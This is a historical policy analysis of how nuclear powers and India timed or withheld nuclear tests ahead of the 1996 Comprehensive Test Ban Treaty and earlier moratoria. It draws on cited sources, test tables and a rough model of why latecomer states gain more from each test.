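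France did what Chirac had promised. It signed the treaty on the day it opened, as did the other four recognised nuclear powers. In April 1998 France and Britain became the first of the five to ratify it, according to the CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*. France finished dismantling its Pacific test centre that August, and it is still the only nuclear power to have given up all its test facilities. France would have to build a new test site before it could resume testing, whereas the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests after 1963.

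## How did China use the years before the 1996 treaty?

By the end of the 1980s China had carried out only 34 nuclear tests, fewer than the United States fired in Nevada in the autumn of 1958. It then tested at about twice its 1980s rate, with eleven more tests between May 1990 and 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Chinese weapon designers had asked for faster testing as early as 1986 because they feared a ban, and they used much of the extra testing to make warheads smaller. The surge was small by American or Soviet standards, but China had so little test data that it probably learned a good deal from each explosion.

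### The report of 1986

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing and challenged President Reagan to sign a ban. According to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a study of the Chinese neutron bomb, Chinese designers worried that Reagan might accept. A ban would have come midway through their work on a smaller hydrogen bomb. A test in December 1984 had shown that the principles worked, but the designers had not yet turned them into a finished warhead.

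China then went 30 months without a test. Its leader, Deng Xiaoping, expected 10 to 15 years of peace and was moving resources into the civilian economy. In 1985 he told the military to be patient (Zhao 2026, *The Bomb is Back*).

In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, who had led the theoretical design of China's first atomic bomb, was dying of cancer. He called two colleagues, Yu Min and Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and together they wrote a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. In Ray's account, they warned that the other nuclear powers might soon need no more tests and that political pressure for a ban could then grow, so China had to speed up its testing and finish a miniaturised warhead before a ban came. They used personal contacts to get the report straight to Deng Xiaoping (no relation to Deng Jiaxian), and the Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

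A Chinese article, Beijing Institute of Technology's *邓稼先：如果有来生，我还选择中国* (2023), gives a similar account. It calls the document a proposal for China's nuclear weapons development plan and credits it with bringing the country to the level of laboratory simulation before the ban.

Both accounts are admiring, were written long after the events, and paraphrase the report without quoting it. The Chinese article first appeared in a party newspaper in 2021, and Ray relied on biographies published from 2000 onwards. But both say the designers wanted to test faster because they expected a ban, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. The designers feared a ban that might come within a few years. The treaty came ten years later, in 1996, and China held its last test on 29 July that year.

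### Eleven tests

Danny Stillman, an intelligence officer from Los Alamos, toured the Chinese weapons laboratories in 1990, and Chinese scientists gave him a history of their tests. Reed (2008) published the resulting list in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Purpose, according to Reed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1990 | 10 to 50 | Probably a Pakistani device |
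| 16 August 1990 | 200 | Partial-yield test of a large warhead |
| 21 May 1992 | 420 | Partial-yield test of a large warhead |
| 25 September 1992 | 10 | First test of a sophisticated new primary |
| 5 October 1993 | 40 to 50 | First use of an explosive that resists accidents |
| 10 June 1994 | 50 | Safety and reliability |
| 7 October 1994 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 15 May 1995 | 140 | Safety and reliability |
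| 17 August 1995 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 8 June 1996 | 5 and 90 | Two devices fired at once |
| 29 July 1996 | 10 | Possibly a final safety test |

Some of the yields are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put the test of May 1992 at about a megaton, more than twice Reed's figure. The total for the whole programme is either 45 or 46 tests, depending on whether the double test of June 1996 counts as one or two. Both totals include the bomb that failed in 1979.

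China carried out eight tests in the 1980s, or 0.8 a year. From January 1990 through July 1996 it averaged about 1.7 a year, and from October 1993 about 2.5. However, Reed lists 16 tests in the 1970s, or 1.6 a year, so the average rate for 1990 to 1996 was close to that of the 1970s. The 1980s are a low baseline, partly because Deng Xiaoping was holding back military spending.

China tested only twice between the designers' report and 1990, so the report did not produce an immediate burst of testing. China responded more clearly after the U.S. Congress made September 1996 the target date for ending American tests. In February 1993, an American intelligence bulletin reported that China planned to accelerate its testing and linked this to growing pressure for a ban in 1996. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) describes this bulletin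 and a September 1994 joint memorandum from two intelligence agencies, titled "Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban".

China had other reasons to improve its weapons. The Congressional Research Service (1997) pointed to India's nuclear programme and to tension over Taiwan. These could explain why China wanted better warheads, but they do not explain why it hurried to finish testing by 1996.

China's race to test before the treaty went more slowly than planned. By October 1994 the CIA was reporting delays. *China continues bomb tests in Xinjiang* (Cheng, 1995), an article in an activist weekly, reports that China had scheduled five tests for 1995, but Reed lists only two that year.

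Drilling may have been one cause. When Stillman visited the test site at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, crews were boring shafts through granite at about two metres a day. The Chinese calculated the required depth in metres as 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A 90-kiloton test therefore needed a shaft about 540 metres deep, which would take roughly nine months to drill, and a 420-kiloton test needed about 15 months of drilling. Crews could, however, work on several shafts at once.

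### Making a hydrogen bomb smaller

A lighter warhead can fit on a smaller missile, which is easier to move and hide, or alongside several others on a large one. China's first nuclear device weighed about 1,550 kilograms and yielded 22 kilotons. By the 1990s, Chinese designers wanted several times that yield from a device weighing less than a tenth as much.

The hard part was shrinking the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the fusion stage. If the primary is too weak, the fusion stage fails and most of the yield is lost. Yu Min compared shrinking the primary to "drawing near a precipice", because nobody knew exactly how small it could be and still work.

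Boosting lets designers make the primary much smaller for the same yield. They put a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into its core. When the core explodes, the gas fuses and releases many neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium before the core flies apart. But the gas ignites only if the fission explosion makes it hot and dense enough, and the designers had to check this with nuclear tests.

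Chinese designers also had little computing power to use in place of tests. In 1990 they had only one supercomputer that could model an explosion in two dimensions, and it was 1,300 kilometres from their offices in Beijing. They travelled back and forth until Beijing got its own in 1993.

The fullest technical history of the programme is by Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard who trained in Beijing. Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, argues that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders had thought. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, sets out Zhang's figures for two of them:

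- The "535", which China tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. This is presumably the explosion of 21 May, which Reed puts at 420 kilotons.
- The "5×5", which China developed between 1992 and 1996, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. Its primary was oval instead of round. (Zhang made up the name, as he did not know the official one.)

By these figures, the 535 released more than a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as China's first bomb. Zhang links the 535 to the DF-31 long-range missile and the 5×5 to the larger DF-41, which can reportedly carry ten warheads.

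Zhang's account conflicts with Reed's. Reed's Chinese sources said that China had finished developing its arsenal by September 1992 and that the later tests were about engineering, safety and reliability. Zhang says several of the later tests produced a new warhead. A senior designer, Xue Bencheng, described one of the 1996 tests as "a great spanning leap" that made miniaturisation possible, which suggests it was more than a safety check. The Independent reported in 1995 that Western specialists also thought the tests were for smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile.

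Safety was a real concern too. In 1990 Chinese scientists told Stillman that an accidental detonation of one of their weapons could produce some nuclear yield. The explosive they tried in 1993 is much harder to set off by accident, but it is also less powerful for its weight, so using it in a small warhead requires redesigning the primary. Some of the tests may well have served both purposes. Reed's sources were describing their work to Americans, so they had reason to stress safety, the more respectable purpose.

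### "A few more", then one more

On 5 October 1993, China carried out its first nuclear test since the other four nuclear powers had stopped testing. The same day, it promised to help conclude a treaty no later than 1996. Over the next three years it kept saying it needed a small number of further tests, without giving a figure.

In October 1994, a senior Chinese Foreign Ministry official told reporters that China planned "a few more" nuclear tests over the next two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests*. He said China needed them "just to show that we can do it", so that nobody would try to blackmail the country. He said China had made a political decision not to test after signing the treaty, but he called the 1996 deadline artificial.

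That week William Perry, the American defence secretary, had offered to discuss computer simulation as a substitute for testing. The official found the idea attractive but expected countries without nuclear weapons to object that sharing simulation methods was another way of spreading nuclear weapons.

On 8 June 1996, after firing two devices at once, China said for the first time when it would stop testing. Its Foreign Ministry announced that China would conduct one more test before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and then begin a moratorium. The statement, which Sha (1996) passed to the negotiators in Geneva in *Letter dated 10 June 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*, described that day's explosion as a single test. Firing the devices together gave the designers two sets of results with the diplomatic damage of only one test.

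China conducted its last test on 29 July and announced its moratorium the same day. TIME's *No More Nukes?* (1996) judged that India was now the only real obstacle to the treaty. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, China suspended testing partly to convince other countries that it would sign on schedule, and it did sign on schedule.

### The complaint of a country that is behind

In June 1993 a group of American scientists and arms control experts met about 25 Chinese weapons experts in Beijing. Hu Side, one of the three men behind the 1986 report, was their host. Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) summarises the Chinese case. The United States had carried out about 1,000 tests, some 20 a year, and China had carried out 38, a little over one a year. A ban would freeze this inequality, along with American and Russian arsenals that would still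 be ten times larger than China's in 2003. The Chinese participants argued that the two largest powers should therefore stop first and that the United States should not set the timetable alone. They added that China needed only a few more tests and did not want to go on indefinitely. (Chinese AI developers could make a similar complaint about a compute cap that came while they were behind.)

The complaint is reasonable, but the number of tests is a poor measure of the advantage a ban would lock in. If both countries had kept testing at their past rates for another ten years, the gap would have grown by about 190 tests, so by that measure a ban would help the country that is behind. China's case is stronger in terms of knowledge, because a country with 38 tests can still learn things from its next few that a country with 1,000 already knows.

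The Americans accepted that the Chinese had a point about fairness, but said the nuclear powers would probably all have to stop together. They warned that if China kept testing after 1996, the others would start again. Each late test also made it harder to persuade countries without nuclear weapons that the nuclear powers meant to give up testing.

China's tests risked provoking other countries to respond. When President Clinton extended the American moratorium in July 1993, he said he would prepare to test again if another country broke the halt. China tested in October, and the White House then told the Department of Energy to prepare for possible tests in 1994, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993). China tested again in May 1995, two days after promising other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show restraint, and American analysts thought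 Japan might cut its aid to China in response.

The United States did not resume testing despite China's tests, and the treaty opened for signature on schedule. But China's tests could have ended the testing halt if Clinton had carried out his threat to resume.

### Why a latecomer learns more from each test

The value of one more test depends on what a laboratory already knows. Its first tests show whether the basic design works, while much later ones may only refine a prediction that was already close.

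Suppose, as a rough model, that each doubling of the number of tests adds the same amount of knowledge. For China, going from 38 tests to 46 is then worth log₂(46/38), or about 0.28 of a doubling. For the United States, going from 1,000 to 1,008 is worth about 0.012. China would therefore learn about 24 times as much from eight more tests as the United States would. The value of testing now, *V* in the first section's inequality, is much higher for the latecomer, so it has reason to hurry even when a ban is less likely.

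Zhang's figures fit this pattern. He rates the 535 as 80 percent as efficient as the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and the 5×5 as 90 percent as efficient as the older W76. China reached those levels with fewer than 5 percent as many tests as the United States. It had also moved faster at the start, exploding a full hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first nuclear test, compared with 86 months for the United States.

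China also learned from sources other than its own tests. Its designers knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and they read American publications closely. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives concluded in 1999 that China had stolen information on the W88 and other American warheads. China denied this, and Zhang largely rejects the idea that espionage helped much. If it did help, hundreds of American tests produced some of the benefit that seems to come from a few Chinese ones.

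A latecomer can also waste tests. China failed in its first four attempts at a neutron bomb, succeeded in 1984, tested a final design in 1988, and then apparently never deployed the weapon. The work still had some value, because the designers had combined it with their research on smaller warheads.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared tests with planned yields of hundreds of tons. China denies this and says it has kept to its testing moratorium.

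The public evidence for the 2020 test is a small, magnitude-2.75 tremor at Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said it would indicate a yield of about 10 tons if the device had been packed tightly in hard, wet rock. But DiNanno accused China of "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Yeaw said this could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more, so the same tremor could come from an explosion of 200 to 400 tons or more.

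Seismometers can show roughly where and when the ground shook. But, as in the earlier dispute over Soviet yields, they cannot determine the size of an explosion without details of the site, and a tremor this small may not even show that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas or debris would be much stronger evidence, but a well-sealed test may not release a detectable amount.

An earlier false alarm is a reason for caution. In August 1997 instruments recorded a magnitude 3.2 tremor near Russia's test site at Novaya Zemlya, while satellites showed unusual activity there. American officials suspected a nuclear test, but further analysis, including a review by outside scientists, dispelled the suspicion. The United States may have better evidence about 2020, such as intercepted messages or human sources, but outsiders cannot confirm the charge or rule it out unless it publishes some of that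 evidence.

Very small tests could still be useful. The first Chinese test to demonstrate boosting yielded only 420 tons, according to Zhang. The Chinese experts in Beijing in 1993 said that tests below a kiloton could matter a great deal militarily, and they doubted that anyone could detect them.

Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, attributes China's progress in warheads since 1996 to secret tests. But the figures he takes from Zhang weaken that argument. If China had already developed the 535 and the 5×5 by July 1996, it could have put modern warheads on its new missiles without another explosion.

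## Which states held back although a ban was coming?

The United States carried out no nuclear tests in the four years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, although US law allowed up to 15. Russia and Britain did not test in those years either. France and China did carry out a last round of tests, but the restraint of the other three shows that a coming ban does not always set off a race. The American case is the most informative because the United States had a working site, a known deadline and legal permission, and President Clinton still decided against testing. Russia and Britain had less choice. India, which had far more to learn from testing, called off its preparations in 1995 but tested in 1998.

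### The law of 1992

In August 1992, with Russia and France already observing moratoria, the U.S. Senate voted 68 to 26 to stop American testing. President Bush signed the measure on 2 October, but in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he called it "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law. Thomas Graham, who became acting head of the government's arms control agency a few months later, writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* (Graham, 2021) that Bush signed because the same bill funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which mattered in an election year.

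U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) laid down this schedule:

- Until 1 July 1993, the United States could not test at all.
- From then until 30 September 1996, it could carry out up to 15 tests, with no more than five in each of three reporting periods. Most had to be of warheads fitted with a modern safety feature. In each period, one test could check the reliability of an ordinary warhead, if the president certified that this was vital to national security, and one could be British.
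- After 30 September 1996, it could not test unless another country did so after that date.

The number 15 was a compromise. The Natural Resources Defense Council added up the available estimates of how many tests the permitted purposes required. The low estimates totaled zero to seven, and the high estimates totaled 16 to 18. Energy Department officials asked for 25, apparently to have spares in case some tests failed.

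American laboratories had seen a ban coming for years. The House of Representatives voted in 1986, 1987 and 1988 to stop tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, though the Senate did not agree. Yet the number of American tests fell, as these counts by the Natural Resources Defense Council show:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
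| United States | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 29 | 9 | 0 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing declined partly because the armed forces had lost interest in many kinds of nuclear weapon, and by the end of 1992 the United States had no new warhead in development. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992, the day before Congress finished work on the bill. The Bush administration had scheduled six more for the following twelve months, so the law stopped tests the administration wanted.

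### Why Clinton used none of the 15

When Clinton took office in January 1993, all the national security agencies except Graham's wanted to carry out the 15 tests. The weapons laboratories assigned six to Livermore, six to Los Alamos and three to Britain. That spring, the laboratories presented their list to Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary. The physicist Frank von Hippel attended the meeting as an outside critic of testing and describes it in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019).

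The list did not fit the law very well. The law allowed mainly safety tests, but the laboratories wanted to test each type of warhead in the stockpile, develop designs with wider margins for error, fill gaps in basic physics and study devices that other countries might build. The one new safety feature on the list was a less sensitive explosive for the Navy's missile warheads, and the Navy did not want it because it could make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range.

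The safety case had other weaknesses. Experts worried most that the missile itself could explode and set off the explosive in the warheads mounted around its top stage. The Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out that such a blast would also detonate the less sensitive explosive. The Navy had already removed the most likely cause, a crane dropping a fully armed missile, by loading missiles and warheads separately.

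Graham's main argument was about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, and many saw a test ban as the nuclear powers' side of the bargain. He expected American tests to lead Russia and France to resume theirs, and thought a permanent extension would then be almost impossible. He also asked how the United States could persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory while showing how much it valued its own.

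At a cabinet-level meeting in May, O'Leary asked for two weeks to study the question. She returned with two laboratory experts, who said that the stockpile would remain safe and reliable for at least ten years even if the government did nothing. She then sided with Graham, as did the White House science adviser. The secretaries of state and defence still wanted the tests, on the grounds that 15 was the deal Congress had made. (Graham remembers General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, leaving the matter to O'Leary, whereas von Hippel was told that Powell opposed her.)

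That left the decision to Clinton, who announced on 3 July 1993 that the halt would continue until at least September 1994 if no other country tested (Clinton, 1993, *The President's Radio Address*). He conceded that more tests could improve safety and reliability and help the country prepare for a ban, but said the damage to nonproliferation would outweigh these benefits.

Clinton had campaigned for a test ban, and his party controlled Congress, so the laboratories would have had trouble overruling O'Leary. But the outcome was not assured, because most of Clinton's senior officials at first favoured testing, including some who supported a ban.

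China's test of October 1993 gave the United States a reason to reconsider. Graham describes a meeting in September, when American intelligence was already sure the test was coming. In May, Les Aspin, the defence secretary, had wanted the 15 tests, but now he said, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone agreed. The White House was less firm in public. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) left open whether the United States would test in 1994 and listed China's response to the appeal for a moratorium among the things Clinton would consider.

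The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot fully explain why the United States held back. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995, when the American testing allowance still had more than 16 months to run. Clinton could then have resumed testing without endangering the extension, as France did that autumn. But he had promised in January to continue the moratorium until the test ban took effect, and the laboratories had other work by then.

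### Paying the laboratories not to test

At the meeting with O'Leary, as von Hippel remembers it, the director of Sandia said the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Victor Reis, who soon took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programme, worked with the laboratories to develop a plan that became known as stockpile stewardship. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) puts its estimated cost at $4 to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing programme.

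Each laboratory received a large new facility. Livermore's has 192 lasers that compress tiny fuel pellets, Los Alamos's takes X-ray pictures of mock warheads as they implode, and Sandia's is for microelectronics and engineering. In Nevada, scientists ran experiments with too little plutonium to start a chain reaction. Partly because the designers with experience of real tests were about to retire, planners also wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993 within ten years, and the programme met that goal.

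The United States, with its much larger store of test data, went straight to simulation without a last campaign like the French one.

In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the U.S. government, reported on whether the country still needed nuclear tests. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) found that the United States could have high confidence in its weapons, citing about 150 tests of modern weapon types over the previous 20 years. The report supported Clinton's decision eight days later to back a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, which he announced in *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (Clinton, 1995). It cannot explain why he turned down the 15 tests, because he had done so two years earlier.

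The JASON report also helps explain why a government with a mature arsenal has little reason to rush tests before a ban. One proposal would have allowed tests of up to 500 tons so that laboratories could check rebuilt warheads. Drell and colleagues replied that a few years of such tests would teach designers some physics but would not directly show that the stockpile was reliable. Warheads age, factories change how they make parts, and the weapons that need checking are those that workers will rebuild decades later, so laboratories cannot test them early.

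Not testing may have hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate. Sidney Drell, who led the JASON study, had favoured carrying out the 15 tests in 1993 because he thought the laboratory directors would then support the treaty. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. One reason was doubt that warheads could be maintained without tests, but opponents also doubted that other countries would comply, and a few more American tests would not have changed that.

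### A Soviet halt without a rebound

The Soviet Union held back during an earlier attempt at a ban. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt through 1986, while the United States kept testing.

In the *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, December 1986), senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defence ministers and the head of the KGB, secretly proposed to resume testing. The United States had carried out 23 tests during the moratorium, and they feared that holding back any longer could harm Soviet security. But they planned to test in 1987 at roughly the same rate as before the moratorium, to keep the goodwill it had earned abroad. They would also wait for the first American test of the year.

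The Soviet Union largely kept to this plan. It averaged 29 tests a year from 1982 to 1984, and at that rate it would have carried out about 46 during the 19-month halt. After resuming in February 1987, it carried out 23 tests that year and 17 in 1988, so it never made up the difference. These counts leave out some Soviet tests that outsiders could not date. Testing did not surge before the halt either. The Soviet Union carried out only nine tests in the first seven months of 1985.

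In 1961, Khrushchev used the end of a moratorium to put pressure on the West over Berlin. Gorbachev, by contrast, was trying to win over Western opinion, and a burst of tests would have defeated that purpose. A backlog of tests makes a burst possible when a moratorium ends, but the government must also want one.

### Russia and Britain had less choice

Soviet testing ended partly because the government was losing places to test. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and a protest movement formed against the site, which held its last test that October. The government moved testing to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, where it also met protests. It carried out one more test there on 24 October 1990, firing eight devices at once. Kazakhstan closed its site in August 1991, and Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons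 Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, one small device was already deep in a shaft in Kazakhstan, where crews could not retrieve it. They destroyed it with ordinary explosives in 1995.

Russia wanted to keep the option of further tests. In February 1992 President Yeltsin ordered preparations for two to four tests on Novaya Zemlya in case the moratorium ended. When American officials asked a senior Russian defence official why Russia was preparing to resume testing, he told them to read their own president's policy. Russian weapons scientists also wanted to keep testing. Radiy Ilkayev, a leading weapons expert, complains in The Moscow Times' *Test Ban Challenged* that politicians had forced the ban on them.

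Yeltsin extended Russia's moratorium on 19 October 1992, 17 days after Bush signed the American law. France tied its halt to American and Russian restraint. If Clinton had used the 15 tests he was allowed, Russia would quite possibly have tested too. Russian restraint still depends partly on the United States. After President Trump's announcement about testing in October 2025, Vladimir Putin told officials to draft proposals for a possible Russian test, according to Reuters' *Putin orders proposals on possible Russian nuclear test* (2025).

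Britain had no test site of its own and had tested in Nevada since 1962. It had a test called Icecap ready for the summer of 1993. Engineers planned to chill a missile warhead with dry ice and detonate it, to see whether the cold of space would affect it. They had drilled a shaft 1,600 feet deep and hung a rack of instruments in the tower above it. The British government told Parliament in November 1992 that the American law permitted it three tests (Hansard, 1992).

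Clinton's decision stopped Icecap. At O'Leary's meeting James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had argued for letting Britain test and said the United States might as well test too. Graham thought neither the laboratories nor Congress would accept a programme that existed only for Britain. The British halt therefore resulted mostly from the American one and should not count as an independent case of restraint.

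### India and Pakistan

India had tested a nuclear device only once, in 1974. In 1995, while negotiators in Geneva were working to complete a test ban treaty the following year, Indian scientists prepared for new tests in the Rajasthan desert. The timing suggests that India was trying to test before the ban. American satellites detected the preparations, the United States protested, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao called off the tests. Accounts differ on how much American pressure influenced his decision.

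India then tried to stop the treaty. On 20 June 1996 it said it would not sign unless the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to a timetable for giving up their weapons, and in August it vetoed the draft in Geneva. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (Medalia 2006, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*). Neither India nor Pakistan signed.

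India kept its legal right to test by refusing to sign the treaty. The treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, and even in force it would have bound only its members. If it was still not in force after three years, in September 1999, the states that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up its entry into force. Indian supporters of testing worried that pressure to sign would grow as that date approached, but the meeting, held in October 1999, had no power to impose the treaty on India.

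India tested three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, 16 months before the treaty's review date. Domestic politics explains this timing better than the treaty. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised to make India an openly nuclear-armed state, took office that March. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, justified the tests to Clinton by citing China's nuclear weapons and the help China had given Pakistan. The treaty may have made delay look risky, but the previous government had faced the same review date and had not tested.

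Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and one on 30 May. These were a response to India's tests and would probably have happened even without the treaty. In September, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said Pakistan would join the treaty if other countries lifted their sanctions and India refrained from testing.

The Indian tests in May 1998 also ended the American ban on testing, because the 1992 act lifted the ban if another country tested after September 1996. Even so, the United States has not tested since.

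### What separated those who rushed from those who did not

| Case | Unfinished work | Able to test? | Tests before the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1995–96 | A submarine warhead and data for simulation | Yes | 6 |
| China, 1993–96 | Smaller and safer warheads | Yes | 7, one of them with two devices |
| United States, 1993–96 | Little, with no new warheads planned | Yes | None |
| Russia, 1991–96 | Some, according to its scientists | Yes, but at only one remote site | None |
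| Britain, 1992–96 | A check on one warhead | Only with American permission | None |
| India, 1995–96 | Most of what a modern arsenal requires | Yes | None |

The clearest difference between the United States and the two states that rushed is how much work each had left to finish. In the rough model used earlier for China, India's five explosions of 1998 were worth about 2.6 doublings, while fifteen more American tests would have been worth about 0.02. The measure is crude, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, so even a large error would still leave a clear difference.

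India shows that a strong technical reason to test is not enough. In 1995 it was poor and needed foreign investment, and American sanctions would have hurt it. France faced mostly protests and boycotts, and it waited until a month after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended to announce its tests. In the first section's inequality, waiting is worth almost nothing to a government that is almost certain a ban will come and hold. If that government still holds back, it must think the harm from a test would outweigh the benefit.

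Who made that judgement also mattered. Weapons scientists in the United States, Russia, France and China all argued for more tests. Mitterrand overruled France's scientists in 1992, and Chirac sided with them three years later, although French simulation had not changed much in between. In Washington, O'Leary had been expected to approve the laboratories' list. If she had, Clinton would have faced an almost united cabinet, and the United States might well have tested too.

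## How many of these tests happened because a ban was coming?

Coming bans probably explain the timing of about 45 nuclear tests: 23 American ones in the autumn of 1958, 12 large American ones in 1975 and 1976, the last six French ones, and about four of the Chinese ones between 1993 and 1996. That is about 2 percent of the 2,058 tests that Fedchenko counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Less certain cases, most of them Soviet, could raise the number of tests to about 80. Most would probably have happened later anyway, and it is much harder to say how many were additional.

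### The episodes compared

Where a limit covered only some kinds of test, the table counts only those kinds. The row for 1961–62 counts every test, because it was unclear what a ban would cover. The 1996 treaty had no fixed starting date, so the table counts its notice period from October 1992, when an American law first named September 1996.

| Episode | Notice period | Tests in the window | Earlier rate | Tests after the date | Documents linking the tests to the deadline |
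|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958 | 70 days | 40 | 23 a year (1955–57) | None until September 1961 | Strong for about 23 tests |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | 70 days | 19 | 10 a year (1955–57) | 2 in November, then none until September 1961 | Weak |
| Britain, 1958 | 70 days | 4 | 4 a year (1955–57) | None until 1962 | None |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1961–62 | None until August 1962 | 244 | 111 in 1958 | Almost all underground | Weak |
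| United States and Soviet Union, atmospheric tests, 1963 | 77 days | 0 | 117 in 1962 | None | No surge |
| United States, tests above 200 kilotons, 1974–76 | Almost 21 months | 12 | 1 in the previous 18 months | None | Strong |
| Soviet Union, tests above 150 kilotons, 1974–76 | Almost 21 months | Unknown | 3.6 a year (1969–73) | None confirmed | None |
| France, 1992–96 | 4 years | 6 | 7 a year (1988–91) | None | Strong |
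| China, 1992–96 | 4 years | 7 | 0.8 a year (1980s) | None acknowledged | Fairly strong |
| United States, 1992–96 | 4 years | 0 | 9 a year (1989–91) | None | No surge |

One test can include several explosions. Under a 1990 US-Soviet rule, underground explosions count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) therefore counts Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions of 28 May 1998 as one test. The rule makes the most difference for the Soviet Union. NRDC counts 969 Soviet explosions in 715 tests, and 1,149 American explosions in 1,054 tests. The U.S. Department of Energy has not applied the rule to its older records, so two simultaneous explosions in September 1982 still count as two American tests.

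Safety experiments matter more for 1958. Norris and Cochran list only 34 in the history of American testing, and 18 of them took place in Nevada that autumn. The table includes them, even though some released no nuclear energy, because the laboratories had to prepare and schedule them like other tests. Fedchenko also includes American safety tests but leaves out British ones.

A counting rule can even create an apparent surge. In May and June 1963, crews at a Nevada bombing range blew up nuclear material with ordinary explosive four times, to see how an accident in storage or transport would scatter it. Fedchenko's figures show four American atmospheric tests in 1963. These are evidently the same four, and a reader could mistake them for a last burst of testing before the treaty. The table leaves them out.

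Lists also disagree about France and China. *France's Nuclear Tests*, a page on the Atomic Archive website, gives 210 tests in its text and 217 in its table. Its companion page, *China's Nuclear Tests*, lists eleven tests from 1991 to 1996, while Fedchenko lists nine, a noticeable difference for a country that tested once or twice a year.

### Working out the baseline for 1958

The United States conducted 77 nuclear tests in 1958, more than the 68 it conducted in the previous three years combined. That was about 54 more than its 1955–57 average of 23 a year. It then conducted none in 1959 or 1960, when the earlier rate would have produced about 45. The surge and the halt together therefore added only nine tests over the three years.

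This calculation assumes a steady rate, but the United States did not test at one. Until 1958 it tested in separate series, and from 1953 to 1957 the main series alternated between Nevada in odd years and the Pacific in even years. On that pattern, 1958 would have been a Pacific year and 1959 a Nevada year, but the United States held series in both places in 1958.

Testing was also increasing. The number of tests in the Pacific years rose by 12, from 6 in 1954 to 18 in 1956, and the number in the Nevada years rose by 14, from 18 in 1955 to 32 in 1957. If both had kept rising by the same amounts every two years, there would have been 30 tests in 1958, 46 in 1959 and 42 in 1960.

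The comparison also depends on the period chosen. A planner in 1958 who believed the halt would last one year was trying to make up only for the tests it would prevent in 1959. The next table therefore compares the 77 actual tests with the number expected over two years and over three.

| Assumption about testing without a halt | Expected, 1958–59 | Difference | Expected, 1958–60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
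| The 1955–57 average continues | 45 | +32 | 68 | +9 |
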